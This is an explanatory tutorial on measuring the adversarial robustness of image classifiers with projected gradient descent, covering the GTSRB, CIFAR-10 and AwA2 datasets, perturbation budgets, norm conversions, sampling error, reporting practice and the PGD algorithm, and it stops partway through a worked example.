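# Testing image classifiers with projected gradient descent on GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and AwA2

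## The three datasets and what a bounded attack is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "horse". Most current classifiers are neural networks, and they label ordinary photographs very well. However, someone who can compute how a network responds to its input can often alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network returns a wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and a classifier robust to the extent that it keeps giving the right label despite such alterations.

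To measure robustness, researchers attack the classifier and count how many images it still classifies correctly. They most often use projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in many small steps to increase the classifier's error while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. They run it on standard collections of labelled images. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024), for example, tested a defence on three of them: GTSRB (German traffic signs), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of vehicles and animals) and AwA2 (photographs of fifty kinds of animal, with a list of each kind's properties).

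### Pictures, classifiers and gradients

A colour picture is a grid of pixels, each with a brightness value for red, green and blue. Files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a file format that uses one byte for an image's label and 3,072 bytes for its pixels, with 1,024 red values followed by 1,024 green and 1,024 blue. Each 32×32 image is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Most attack code divides the values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1 and one brightness level equals 1/255.

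The classifier is a function of that list, with adjustable parameters θ, often millions of them. For an image x, it computes a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability. Training also needs a measure of how bad an answer is, called the loss, L(θ, x, y), where y is the true label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. For a picture of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.1 if the classifier gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1.

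A gradient is a list of slopes. During training, software computes how fast the loss changes with each parameter, then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same software can hold the parameters fixed and compute how fast the loss changes with each pixel value instead. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient contains 3,072 slopes, one per pixel value.

An attacker uses those slopes to raise the loss instead. If every pixel value may move by at most ε, the best move, to a first approximation, is to shift each value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. Each shift has little effect on its own, but the effects of thousands of shifts add up, which partly explains why changes too faint to see can flip a label. The approximation holds only close to the starting picture because the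 loss is a curved function, so PGD takes many short steps and recomputes the slopes after each one.

### What the attacker may know and change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Counting successful attacks requires a definition of "slightly". The threat model provides one by specifying what the attacker knows and which changes to the input are allowed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "attack model" and defines a set S of allowed changes for every image x. The attacker picks a change δ from S, and the classifier receives x + δ.

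In most PGD work S contains every change up to a certain size, the perturbation budget ε. Size needs a norm, a rule for turning a list of 3,072 changes into one number, and two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. In pixel space, an ℓ∞ budget limits the attacked image to a box centred on the original, and an ℓ2 budget limits it to a ball.

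An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to eight brightness levels each. Changing every value by the full eight levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range, or every value by a little over two levels. A budget such as "ε = 0.5" can therefore be interpreted only if the norm and the scale of the pixel values are also known.

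Norms only roughly approximate human perception. Mądry and colleagues want S to capture which pictures look alike to people. They treat the ℓ∞ box as a natural starting point and leave better notions of similarity to later research. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a very large ℓ∞ change that nobody would notice. A sticker on a road sign also falls outside a small ℓ∞ budget, and it is arguably the more realistic threat. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) studies that case on GTSRB, with an attacker who may repaint one square covering 2.4% of the picture in any way but may not change anything else. Robustness to small changes everywhere does not imply robustness to a large change in one place, or the reverse.

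The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's design and parameters and can compute any gradient, which standard PGD assumes. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters and may, for instance, build adversarial examples on a different network and hope that they transfer to the target. Mądry and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks they tested and more than 64% against the weaker black-box and transfer attacks.

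### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a specified attack with a specified budget. Images that the classifier mislabels before the attack count as failures in both. If clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 50%, then out of every hundred test images, the classifier mislabels ten before the attack, and the attack makes it mislabel another forty.

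Those fifty withstood one attack, PGD, which searches for an adversarial example and may fail to find one that exists within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the share of images that would withstand every allowed change, and a better attack can only lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the same share, because it counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly and a proof shows that no change within the budget would make the label wrong.

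Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered images, and the resulting networks are easy to attack. Adversarial training trains the network on attacked images instead, generated as training proceeds. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The expression inside the bracket is the attack, which uses the allowed change δ that makes the loss as large as possible for one image x with true label y. The symbol 𝔼 averages that worst-case loss over images drawn from the data distribution 𝒟. The outer "min" is the training, which looks for the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible. In this formula, the adversary already knows the network and can alter every image within the allowed limits.

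For each batch of images, the training program attacks the images using the network's current parameters, then updates the parameters on the attacked images with their original labels. It cannot prepare the attacked images once and reuse them throughout training, because the updates keep changing the weaknesses those images exploit. The attacks add considerable computation, since each attack step needs its own gradient computation in addition to the one for the update.

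If the program could solve the inner problem exactly, and the loss were small for every image, no allowed change could fool the network on those images. The program cannot do this because the loss has many separate peaks as a function of δ, and gradient steps may climb a low one. Mądry and colleagues argue from experiment that this matters less than one might fear, because the peaks PGD reached from different random starting points had very similar heights. They accept that isolated higher peaks may exist.

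### GTSRB: German traffic signs

Johannes Stallkamp, Marc Schlipsing, Jan Salmen and Christian Igel built the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) for a competition at a neural-network conference in 2011. Earlier work on sign recognition had mostly used private data, so nobody could compare the results. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp et al., 2012) gives the fullest account of the dataset.

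The GTSRB team recorded about ten hours of video from a car on German roads, in daylight, in March, October and November 2010. Annotators used software to mark and label the signs by hand, which produced 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. The team then discarded any sign with fewer than 30 images and any class with fewer than nine signs, and kept 30 images of each remaining sign, evenly spaced along the car's approach. That left 51,840 images in 43 classes.

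The signs in GTSRB measure from 15×15 to 222×193 pixels, and some are blurred or overexposed. About a third are speed limits, which differ from one another only in their digits. The networks in the competition needed inputs of one fixed size, so the teams rescaled every image, to 48×48 pixels in the winning entry and 32×32 in another. Robustness researchers also have to rescale the images, and they choose the resolution themselves.

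GTSRB contains thirty images of each physical sign, so its images are not independent observations. Stallkamp and colleagues kept all images of a sign in the same subset, so that no sign appears in both training and test data, but the 12,630 test images still show only 421 different signs. The winning system in the competition labelled 99.46% of the test images correctly, against 99.22% for the best human. More than 15% of that system's errors came from a single right-of-way sign, a yellow diamond that was overexposed in half its images. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point on GTSRB are therefore less reliable than they would be on 12,630 independent images.

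### Why the GTSRB counts disagree

Papers and software list GTSRB as having 26,640, 39,209, 39,270 or 51,840 images. All four numbers come from how the competition was run. In *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011) divided the data into Set I, with about half of the images, and Sets II and III, with about a quarter each. In the online stage, teams trained on Set I and submitted predictions for Set II. For the final at the conference, they could train on both sets, and the organisers tested them on Set III, which nobody but the organisers had seen.

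The dates come from the release log on the competition's website, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*. In the log, the organisers declared the combined set of July 2011 the official training set for the final "as well as for any subsequent evaluation".

| Part | Released | Images | Physical signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set I (online training) | December 2010 | 26,640 | 888 |
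| Set II (online test) | January 2011 | 12,569 | 419 |
| Sets I and II (official training set) | July 2011 | 39,209 | 1,307 |
| Set III (official test set) | August 2011 | 12,630 | 421 |
| Everything | | 51,839 | 1,728 |

The figure 39,209 comes from the organisers' old download text, a copy of which remains on the programming site CSDN. The count for Set II is 39,209 minus 26,640, and the numbers of signs are calculated from the rule of 30 images per sign.

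The total is one image short of the 51,840 in the 2012 paper. Under the 30-image rule, every count should be a multiple of 30, but the training set has 39,209 images, one less than such a multiple, so one training sign must have 29 images. The gap is harmless, but it explains why reported totals can differ by one.

The smaller training set still circulates widely, and Torchvision, the image library of the machine-learning framework PyTorch, is a likely reason. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.gtsrb*, its loader downloads a training archive called "GTSRB-Training_fixed.zip" and pairs it with the official test set. The organisers corrected some faulty size annotations in January 2011, when Set I was the only training data released, so the word "fixed" suggests that the archive contains Set I. One copy of GTSRB on the data-sharing site Hugging Face has 39,209 training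 images, and another has 26,640. Saxena and colleagues also train on 26,640 images and give the size of the whole dataset as 39,270, which includes the 12,630 test images. That total is easy to confuse with the 39,209 images in the official training set alone.

All these versions share the same test set, but their training data differ. Set I has about a third fewer training images than the official set and covers 419 fewer physical signs. If two papers report different robust accuracies and only one used the full training set, some of the difference may come from the training data rather than the defence.

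### CIFAR-10: small photographs in ten classes

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created CIFAR-10 at the University of Toronto. It is named after its funder, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. In *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, Krizhevsky (2009) studied generative models, which learn the structure of pictures without labels. He needed labelled pictures to test whether the learned features helped with recognising objects.

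The images in CIFAR-10 come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that groups at MIT and New York University assembled by entering English nouns into image search engines and shrinking the results to 32×32 pixels. Each picture was labeled with its search term, and these labels were very unreliable, so Krizhevsky's group paid students by the hour to check them. Each student took one class, looked through the pictures found under that word and under narrower terms (for "ship", also "cargo ship" and "frigate"), and rejected those that did not belong.

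The instructions were fairly strict. The class name had to be a likely answer to the question of what was in the picture, and the picture had to look like a photograph and show one prominent object of the class. Odd viewpoints and partly hidden objects were welcome as long as the object was still recognisable. Students were told to leave out a picture if in doubt, because wrongly including one did more damage than wrongly excluding it. The researchers then checked every label and removed near-duplicates by comparing pictures in the ℓ2 norm, which attackers now use to measure their budgets.

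CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It is split into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. Because the images are all the same size and the classes are balanced, the evaluator avoids several decisions that GTSRB requires. Some classes are easier to confuse than others. Krizhevsky's early classifiers often mistook cats for dogs but seldom mistook animals for vehicles. An attacker who accepts any wrong label therefore probably has an easier job with a cat than with a truck.

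CIFAR-10 soon came to be used beyond its original purpose, as a general benchmark for image classification, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Tiny Images, the dataset it was drawn from, has since been withdrawn over sensitive content, according to another entry in the repository, but CIFAR-10 remains in use.

### AwA2: animals and their attributes

Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal. Yongqin Xian, Christoph Lampert, Bernt Schiele and Zeynep Akata released it for research on zero-shot learning, which means recognising classes that never occurred in training. AwA2 describes each kind of animal using 85 attributes. A system that has learned from other animals what "striped" and "hoofed" look like can use such a description to recognise a zebra without having seen one.

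AwA2 assigns attributes to each animal class rather than to each picture. A single table has a row for each of the 50 animals and a column for each of the 85 attributes, and every picture inherits its animal's row. If that row includes a tail, a close-up of the animal's face is still labelled as having a tail. The labels used to train a separate attribute detector therefore contain no information beyond the animal's name, so the detector may learn to recognise animals that have tails rather than the tails themselves. An attack that disguises the animal could then mislead both the classifier and the detector.

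Zero-shot research also splits the data unusually, by holding out whole classes. An ordinary classifier cannot name an animal that was missing from its training data, so robustness researchers need a different split, in which every class they test appears in both the training and test sets. The AwA2 photographs are much larger than those in CIFAR-10 and vary in size, so they too must be rescaled.

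### What the three have in common

The three datasets complement one another. GTSRB tests traffic-sign recognition, a safety-related task in which misreading a stop sign can cause a crash. Researchers have published results for far more defences on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks many of them. AwA2 includes attributes that researchers can turn into rules.

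In *CARE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) train one network to name the animal and others to detect its attributes, and connect them through knowledge rules, which are hand-written implications such as "panda implies furry". An attacker who wants a dolphin to pass for a panda must then also fool the "furry" detector. Otherwise the answers contradict each other, and the system can correct the mistake. The same method can be applied to traffic signs because their shapes are part of their legal design. Kang and colleagues use "stop sign implies octagon", as well as rules in the opposite direction, from a sign's content to its class. The sign's shape is normally visible in every GTSRB picture, so it is easier to check than many of the animal attributes.

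Stallkamp's group built GTSRB to hold a fair contest between sign recognisers, Krizhevsky built CIFAR-10 to test learned features, and Xian's group built AwA2 to compare zero-shot methods. None of the datasets was meant to measure robustness, and none came with a threat model or a perturbation budget. Only CIFAR-10 fixes both the image size and a train-test split that suits an ordinary classifier. Whoever runs the attack has to choose the rest, and two groups attacking the same dataset may choose differently.

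## Choosing the test images and the size of the perturbation

Before running an attack, an evaluator has to decide which images to attack and how much the attack may change each one. Mistakes in these choices are hard to notice later, because an attack on unsuitable images or with the wrong perturbation size still produces a plausible result.

### The full test set or a sample

PGD is expensive to run on a large network, so many researchers attack only a sample of the test images. If a share p of n independently drawn images withstands the attack, the 95% interval is approximately

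$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a robust accuracy of 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard. For a slightly less robust classifier, at 73.7%, the 95% confidence interval is ±0.9 points on 10,000 images, ±2.7 on 1,000 and ±3.9 on 500. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many images. The interval describes how the classifier would do on new images of the same kind. Attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images gives the exact score on that test set, apart from any randomness in the attack, but another 10,000 photographs would give a slightly different score.

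Comparing two classifiers takes fewer images if both are tested on the same ones. If classifier A scores 73.7% on 1,000 images and classifier B scores 71.7% on a separate random sample of 1,000, the interval on the difference is ±3.9 points, and A's lead could easily be luck. On shared images, much of the sampling variation cancels because an image that is hard for one classifier tends to be hard for the other. The interval then depends on how many images they disagree on. If only A withstood the attack on 40 images and only B on 20, the interval shrinks to ±1.5 points and the lead is probably real. Readers cannot calculate this interval if a paper reports only the two percentages, because they also need the counts of 40 and 20.

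To save computing time in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) attacked a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set, or 2,500 images, and re-tested earlier models on the same images. The scores were about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. Sampling could explain the difference, since the score on a random quarter can easily differ from the score on the full test set by a point or more. However, Wang also cut the attack from 100 steps to 40 and left out one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the standard set that RobustBench uses. Wang attributes the higher scores to images that were still classified correctly only because the attack was weaker. The scores are therefore comparable with one another, but not quite with those on RobustBench. Wang's smallest reported gain on CIFAR-10 is 1.6 points, a net 40 images out of 2,500. That exceeds chance variation as long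 as the two models' results differ on fewer than about 400 images.

The formula assumes that the images are independent, but the 30 pictures of each GTSRB sign are not. If the results for pictures of the same sign were independent, a score of 73.7% on the 12,630 test images would have a margin of error of ±0.8 points. If all 30 always succeeded or failed together, the test set would amount to 421 observations and the margin would be ±4.2 points. The true margin is between these two values, and an evaluator can estimate it by resampling whole signs instead of single images.

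Each group has to draw its own test set from AwA2. Zhang and colleagues trained on 80% of each animal's photographs and tested on ten of the remaining photographs per animal, 500 in total. This gives every animal equal weight, but the overall score has a margin of error of around four points, and ten images are far too few to compare one animal with another. The draw also has to be random, because AwA2 stores its photographs in one folder per animal and the first 500 in alphabetical order are all antelopes.

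Attack code often skips images that the classifier already gets wrong, as Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) did in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. This saves time and doesn't distort accuracy under attack, as long as the skipped images still count as failures. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly before the attack and 50 after it, dividing by 90 gives an accuracy under attack of 55.6% instead of 50%.

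### All classes or a subset

GTSRB has 43 classes, but much of the work with knowledge rules uses only 12. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021) used 14,880 training images, 972 validation images and 3,888 test images from 12 classes, all at 32×32. Zhang and colleagues' 12 classes are stop, priority road, yield, construction area, keep right, turn left, do not enter, no vehicles, end of previous limitation, and the speed limits 20, 50 and 120.

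In the counts from 2021, the validation and test sets add up to 4,860 images, which is exactly 162 signs with 30 pictures each, but neither set's size is a multiple of 30. Some signs therefore probably have pictures in both sets, which would give settings tuned on the validation images a small advantage on the test images.

A task with fewer classes is easier to defend because the attacker usually accepts any wrong label. An image is safe only if no perturbation within the budget makes a wrong class score higher than the right one. Removing a wrong class from a fixed classifier's possible answers leaves the attacker one fewer target, so an image that was safe before remains safe. The benefit is greatest when the removed classes resemble those that remain. For example, a 50 sign differs from a 30, 60 or 80 sign by a few strokes of one digit, and the 12-class set contains none of those three.

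Researchers normally retrain the network on the smaller set. The argument does not prove the result for that case, but the available measurements agree with it. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images as CIFAR-10, but 100 finer classes instead of 10. At the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Bunzel found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for 98 CIFAR-10 models and 32.12% for 38 CIFAR-100 models. Similar classes explain only part of this difference, because CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class. Mean clean accuracy falls too, from 87.49% to 66.61%.

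Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes: planes, birds and ships. It fell further short of the best achievable robustness than networks in earlier two-class experiments, and they conclude that current training methods work less well as classes are added. The distance between classes also matters. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, cites theoretical work by Pydi and Jog in which robustness improves as the classes move apart.

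Knowledge rules also work better with fewer classes. Zhang and colleagues let an attribute imply a class if no other class has that attribute. Among their 12 signs, only the construction sign is an upright triangle, so recognising that shape is enough to identify the sign. The full dataset of 43 classes has more than a dozen warning signs with that shape. A score on the 12 classes is therefore valid for that task but does not predict the score on the full dataset.

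### The usual budgets and where they come from

Most papers on CIFAR-10 use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. RobustBench has a ranking for each, and Bunzel counted 98 models in the ℓ∞ ranking and 20 in the ℓ2 ranking. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the ℓ∞ ranking uses 4/255.

*RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, took its budgets from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same. Mądry and colleagues used eight brightness levels on CIFAR-10 in 2017. That value is now a convention, and keeping it let later researchers compare their defences with the earlier network. The ℓ2 value of 0.5 is also a convention, but its origin is less obvious.

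The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations also differ in severity. Mean robust accuracy is 53.44% in the ℓ∞ ranking and 76.36% in the ℓ2 ranking. The rankings contain different models, so the means are not directly comparable, but Bunzel also regards an ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.5 as the weaker threat.

GTSRB and AwA2 have no RobustBench ranking and no agreed perturbation budget. The 2021 work on 12 traffic signs trained networks with ε from 4 to 32, which makes sense only if pixel values run from 0 to 255. Zhang and colleagues report ℓ2 radii up to 1.2 on GTSRB and up to 2.4 on AwA2. Readers have to convert such numbers before comparing them.

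### Converting between norms and image sizes

For an image with d pixel values, the two norms of a change δ satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right one when every value changes by the same amount. An ℓ2 change of length r spread evenly over the image therefore changes each value by r/√d. For a 32×32 colour image, √d is about 55.4, so a length of 0.25 changes each value by 0.0045, or 1.15 grey levels out of 255. For a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, √d is about 388, and the same length changes each value by 0.16 grey levels.

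| Image size | Pixel values | ℓ2 0.25, spread evenly | ℓ2 0.5, spread evenly | Greatest ℓ2 length at ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 1.15 levels | 2.30 levels | 1.74 |
| 48×48 | 6,912 | 0.77 levels | 1.53 levels | 2.61 |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 0.16 levels | 0.33 levels | 12.2 |

Zhang and colleagues resized AwA2 photographs to 224×224. At that size, a perturbation of a given ℓ2 radius is seven times fainter than on CIFAR-10's 32×32 images. Enlarging a picture sevenfold in each direction turns each pixel into 49 copies, which multiplies the ℓ2 distance between any two pictures by √49, or 7, and leaves their ℓ∞ distance unchanged. An ℓ2 radius of 0.25 on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to 1.75 on AwA2.

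The largest radius that Zhang and colleagues report on AwA2 is twice their largest on GTSRB, but spread evenly over the image, it changes each value by 1.6 levels, compared with 5.5 on GTSRB. Kang and colleagues use ℓ2 bounds on all three datasets, so their bounds need the same conversion.

Budget sizes can be converted between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but accuracy scores cannot, because a classifier can do well under one budget and badly under the other. Of the two usual CIFAR-10 budgets, only ℓ2 0.5 allows a large change to a single value, and only ℓ∞ 8/255 allows a change of eight levels to every value. Croce and colleagues attacked two handwritten-digit networks with an ℓ2 budget of 2.0. The network trained against ℓ2 changes kept 67.2% accuracy under the most successful attack, and the one trained against ℓ∞ changes kept 3.2%.

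A proof of robustness to one set of changes also applies to any set that lies entirely inside it. A certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 on a CIFAR-10 image therefore also covers every ℓ∞ change up to 1.15/255. Covering ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 this way would require a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

### Scaling, resizing and rounding

Image software uses several scales for pixel values, and ε has to be on the same scale as the images. If the values run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by only four brightness levels instead of eight. If they run from 0 to 255, it allows a change of about a thirtieth of one level, and robust accuracy is almost equal to clean accuracy.

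Normalisation causes a subtler version of this error. Many programs subtract the average of each colour channel from the pixel values and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If the attack changes the normalised values by up to 8/255, the actual pixels change by up to about two levels instead of eight, and the classifier looks far more robust than it is. Making normalisation the first layer of the network fixes this, because the attack then works on ordinary pixel values.

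Clipping can cause an error in the opposite direction. After each step, PGD code usually clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Normalised values have an average of zero, so the same clipping would replace everything darker than average with the average. The network then fails because the clipping has damaged the picture, even if the attack has done nothing. Running the complete attack code with a budget of zero will expose this mistake, because the resulting accuracy should equal the clean accuracy.

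The order of resizing and attacking matters for GTSRB and AwA2. Most evaluations resize first and attack the network's input. An attacker who alters the original photograph must make changes that survive the resizing. Shrinking a 222×193 sign to 32×32 averages roughly 42 original pixels into each new one. Fine-grained changes cancel out, and a change that survives needs an ℓ2 length about 6.5 times as large in the original photograph as in the resized image.

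Small signs have the reverse problem, because a 15×15 sign contains 675 values, but after enlargement to 32×32 the attacker can adjust 3,072 values separately and create pictures that enlarging a 15×15 image could not produce. Perturbing before or after resizing is defensible, but the two orders represent different attackers. The same ε limits changes to the original pixels in the first case and to the resized pixels in the second.

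Rounding matters if the attacker has to submit an ordinary image file, because PGD computes fractions of a brightness level and most files store only whole levels. Rounding weakens an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 only slightly, since many of its changes are exactly eight levels. Some papers shorten 8/255 to 0.031, which is 7.9 levels, so an attacker restricted to whole levels can change each value by at most seven.

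Rounding affects small ℓ2 budgets much more. It completely removes the evenly spread change of 0.16 levels on a 224×224 image. If values can change only by whole levels, an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 allows at most 4,064 values to change by one level each. That covers every value in a CIFAR-10 image but fewer than 3% of the values in a 224×224 image. An evaluator who wants results for real files should round the attacked image and check that it is still within the budget before classifying it.

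### When a budget is too large

Robust accuracy is meaningful only if the original label is still right after the attack. An ℓ∞ budget of 128/255 is clearly too large, because the attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey. It is harder to find the smallest budget at which an attack can make the original label wrong.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between classes. For every CIFAR-10 training image, they searched for the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.212, or about 54 brightness levels. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220.

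If two pictures with different labels are at most 2ε apart, where ε is the budget, the picture halfway between them is within ε of both, so any label a classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. At ε = 8/255, 2ε is 0.063, less than a third of the smallest distance between pictures with different labels.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a robust classifier exists whenever the classes are separated. If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each image to the class with the nearest member. An image changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other, so the classifier labels it correctly. By this reasoning, overlapping classes do not explain why networks trained on CIFAR-10 make so many errors at 8/255.

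ℓ2 measurements give a similar picture. Dai and colleagues linked CIFAR-10 training images from different classes whenever an attacker could turn them into the same picture, and from these links computed a lower bound on any classifier's error rate. The bound was zero at ℓ2 budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, well above the usual 0.5. The best certified models they found had error rates of 60% and 80% at those budgets. The ideal classifier in this calculation may memorise the training images, however, so the result does not show that a network could learn to do as well on new ones.

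Distances between images in a dataset are only a rough guide to the largest sensible budget. A single bad label can make the smallest distance between classes zero. On SVHN, a collection of house numbers, Yang and colleagues got a minimum of 0.094 only after setting aside three of the 73,257 training images. These three were duplicates with conflicting labels or extremely noisy. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when classes are separated, an image can lie closer to an example of another class than to any other example of its own.

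The class separation distance is also a poor guide to the perturbation budget for training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a training budget less than a fifth of the value derived from that distance.

A more basic objection is that a picture can lose its label without coming near any other picture in the dataset. If an object differs from its background by no more than 2ε, an ℓ∞ attacker can erase it by darkening one and brightening the other. At ε = 8/255, this applies to contrasts of up to 16 levels. Few clear photographs depend on so little contrast, but the digits on a badly exposed traffic sign might.

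Yang and colleagues did not measure GTSRB or AwA2. Comparing every GTSRB test image with the full official training set takes about 495 million distance calculations, which is feasible on one graphics card. Anyone who proposes a maximum perturbation size for traffic signs could run that comparison and inspect the attacked images with the lowest contrast.

### What to report

Croce and colleagues give most of the settings that another group would need to repeat their test on handwritten digits: the first 500 test images, pixel values from 0 to 1, 40 PGD steps of size ε/4, and either one starting point or 10,000. For the three datasets here, a report should state:

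- the version of the dataset and the training set, which for GTSRB means 26,640 or 39,209 images;
- the number of test images, the method of selecting them, and whether every classifier faced the same ones;
- the names of the classes, if the test uses a subset;
- the image size at which the attack ran, with any cropping or resizing before or after it;
- the norm, ε and the scale of the pixel values;
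- whether the attack ran before or after normalisation, and whether the final images had whole brightness levels;
- the name of the attack, the number and size of its steps, and the number of starting points;
- clean accuracy on the same images, and whether images misclassified before the attack count as failures.

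## Running a projected gradient descent attack

Once the evaluator has fixed the images, the norm and the budget ε, the attack searches among the images within ε of each original for one that the classifier gets wrong.

### The algorithm

For an image x with true label y, a step size α and a limit of T steps, the program does the following:

1. Draw a random change within the budget and add it to x. The result is the starting image x⁰.
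2. Run the classifier on the current image xᵗ to get the loss (the forward pass), then compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel values (the backward pass).
3. Move the image by α in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If the total change now exceeds ε, replace the image with the nearest one inside the budget. This is the projection.
5. Clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is a valid picture.
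6. Classify the new image. If the label is wrong, save the image and stop. Otherwise go back to line 2, up to T times.

The norm determines lines 3 and 4. For an ℓ∞ budget, one update is

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{[x-\varepsilon,\,x+\varepsilon]}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)\Big)$$

and for an ℓ2 budget it is

$$u = x^t + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2} - x, \qquad x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(x + \min\big(1,\ \varepsilon/\|u\|_2\big)\,u\Big)$$

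Both steps follow from one rule. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) state it for any norm: among all moves of a given size, the attack takes the one with the largest inner product with the gradient. In the ℓ∞ norm, that again means shifting every value by the full amount, here α. In the ℓ2 norm, the best move is parallel to the gradient, so values with steep slopes change a lot and the others hardly change.

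To project onto the ℓ∞ box, the program resets each value above x + ε or below x − ε to the limit it exceeded. To project onto the ℓ2 ball, it scales down the whole change u to length ε if u is longer than that. Clipping to valid pixel values afterwards cannot push the change over either limit on its size, because the original values already lie between 0 and 1 and clipping only moves a value closer to its original.

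The name "projected gradient descent" is a little misleading because the attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, also objects that the textbook method adds a multiple of the gradient, while practitioners add its sign. The textbook version is awkward here because gradients vary so much in size. For one of the losses they tried, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A fixed multiple of such a gradient would hardly move the image at first and later move it all the way across the perturbation budget. With the sign, every step has the same known size, which is the reason Mądry and colleagues give for using it.

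Line 6 matters because the image with the highest loss is not always misclassified. For example, if a classifier with three classes gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each, the cross-entropy loss is 0.92 and the label is still right. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, the loss is only 0.80, but the label is wrong. A program should therefore keep any misclassified image it finds and use the loss only to rank images that are still classified correctly. Some popular software does not check for misclassified images along the way. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard PGD implementations in the attack libraries Foolbox, CleverHans and ART always run all T steps.

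### An example by hand

In a small example, a linear scorer with weights w = (2, −1, 1) and bias −1 classifies a "picture" with three pixel values, x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.8). The scorer multiplies each value by its weight, then sums the results and the bias. A positive score means "stop sign". Here the score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the scorer correctly labels the picture "stop sign".

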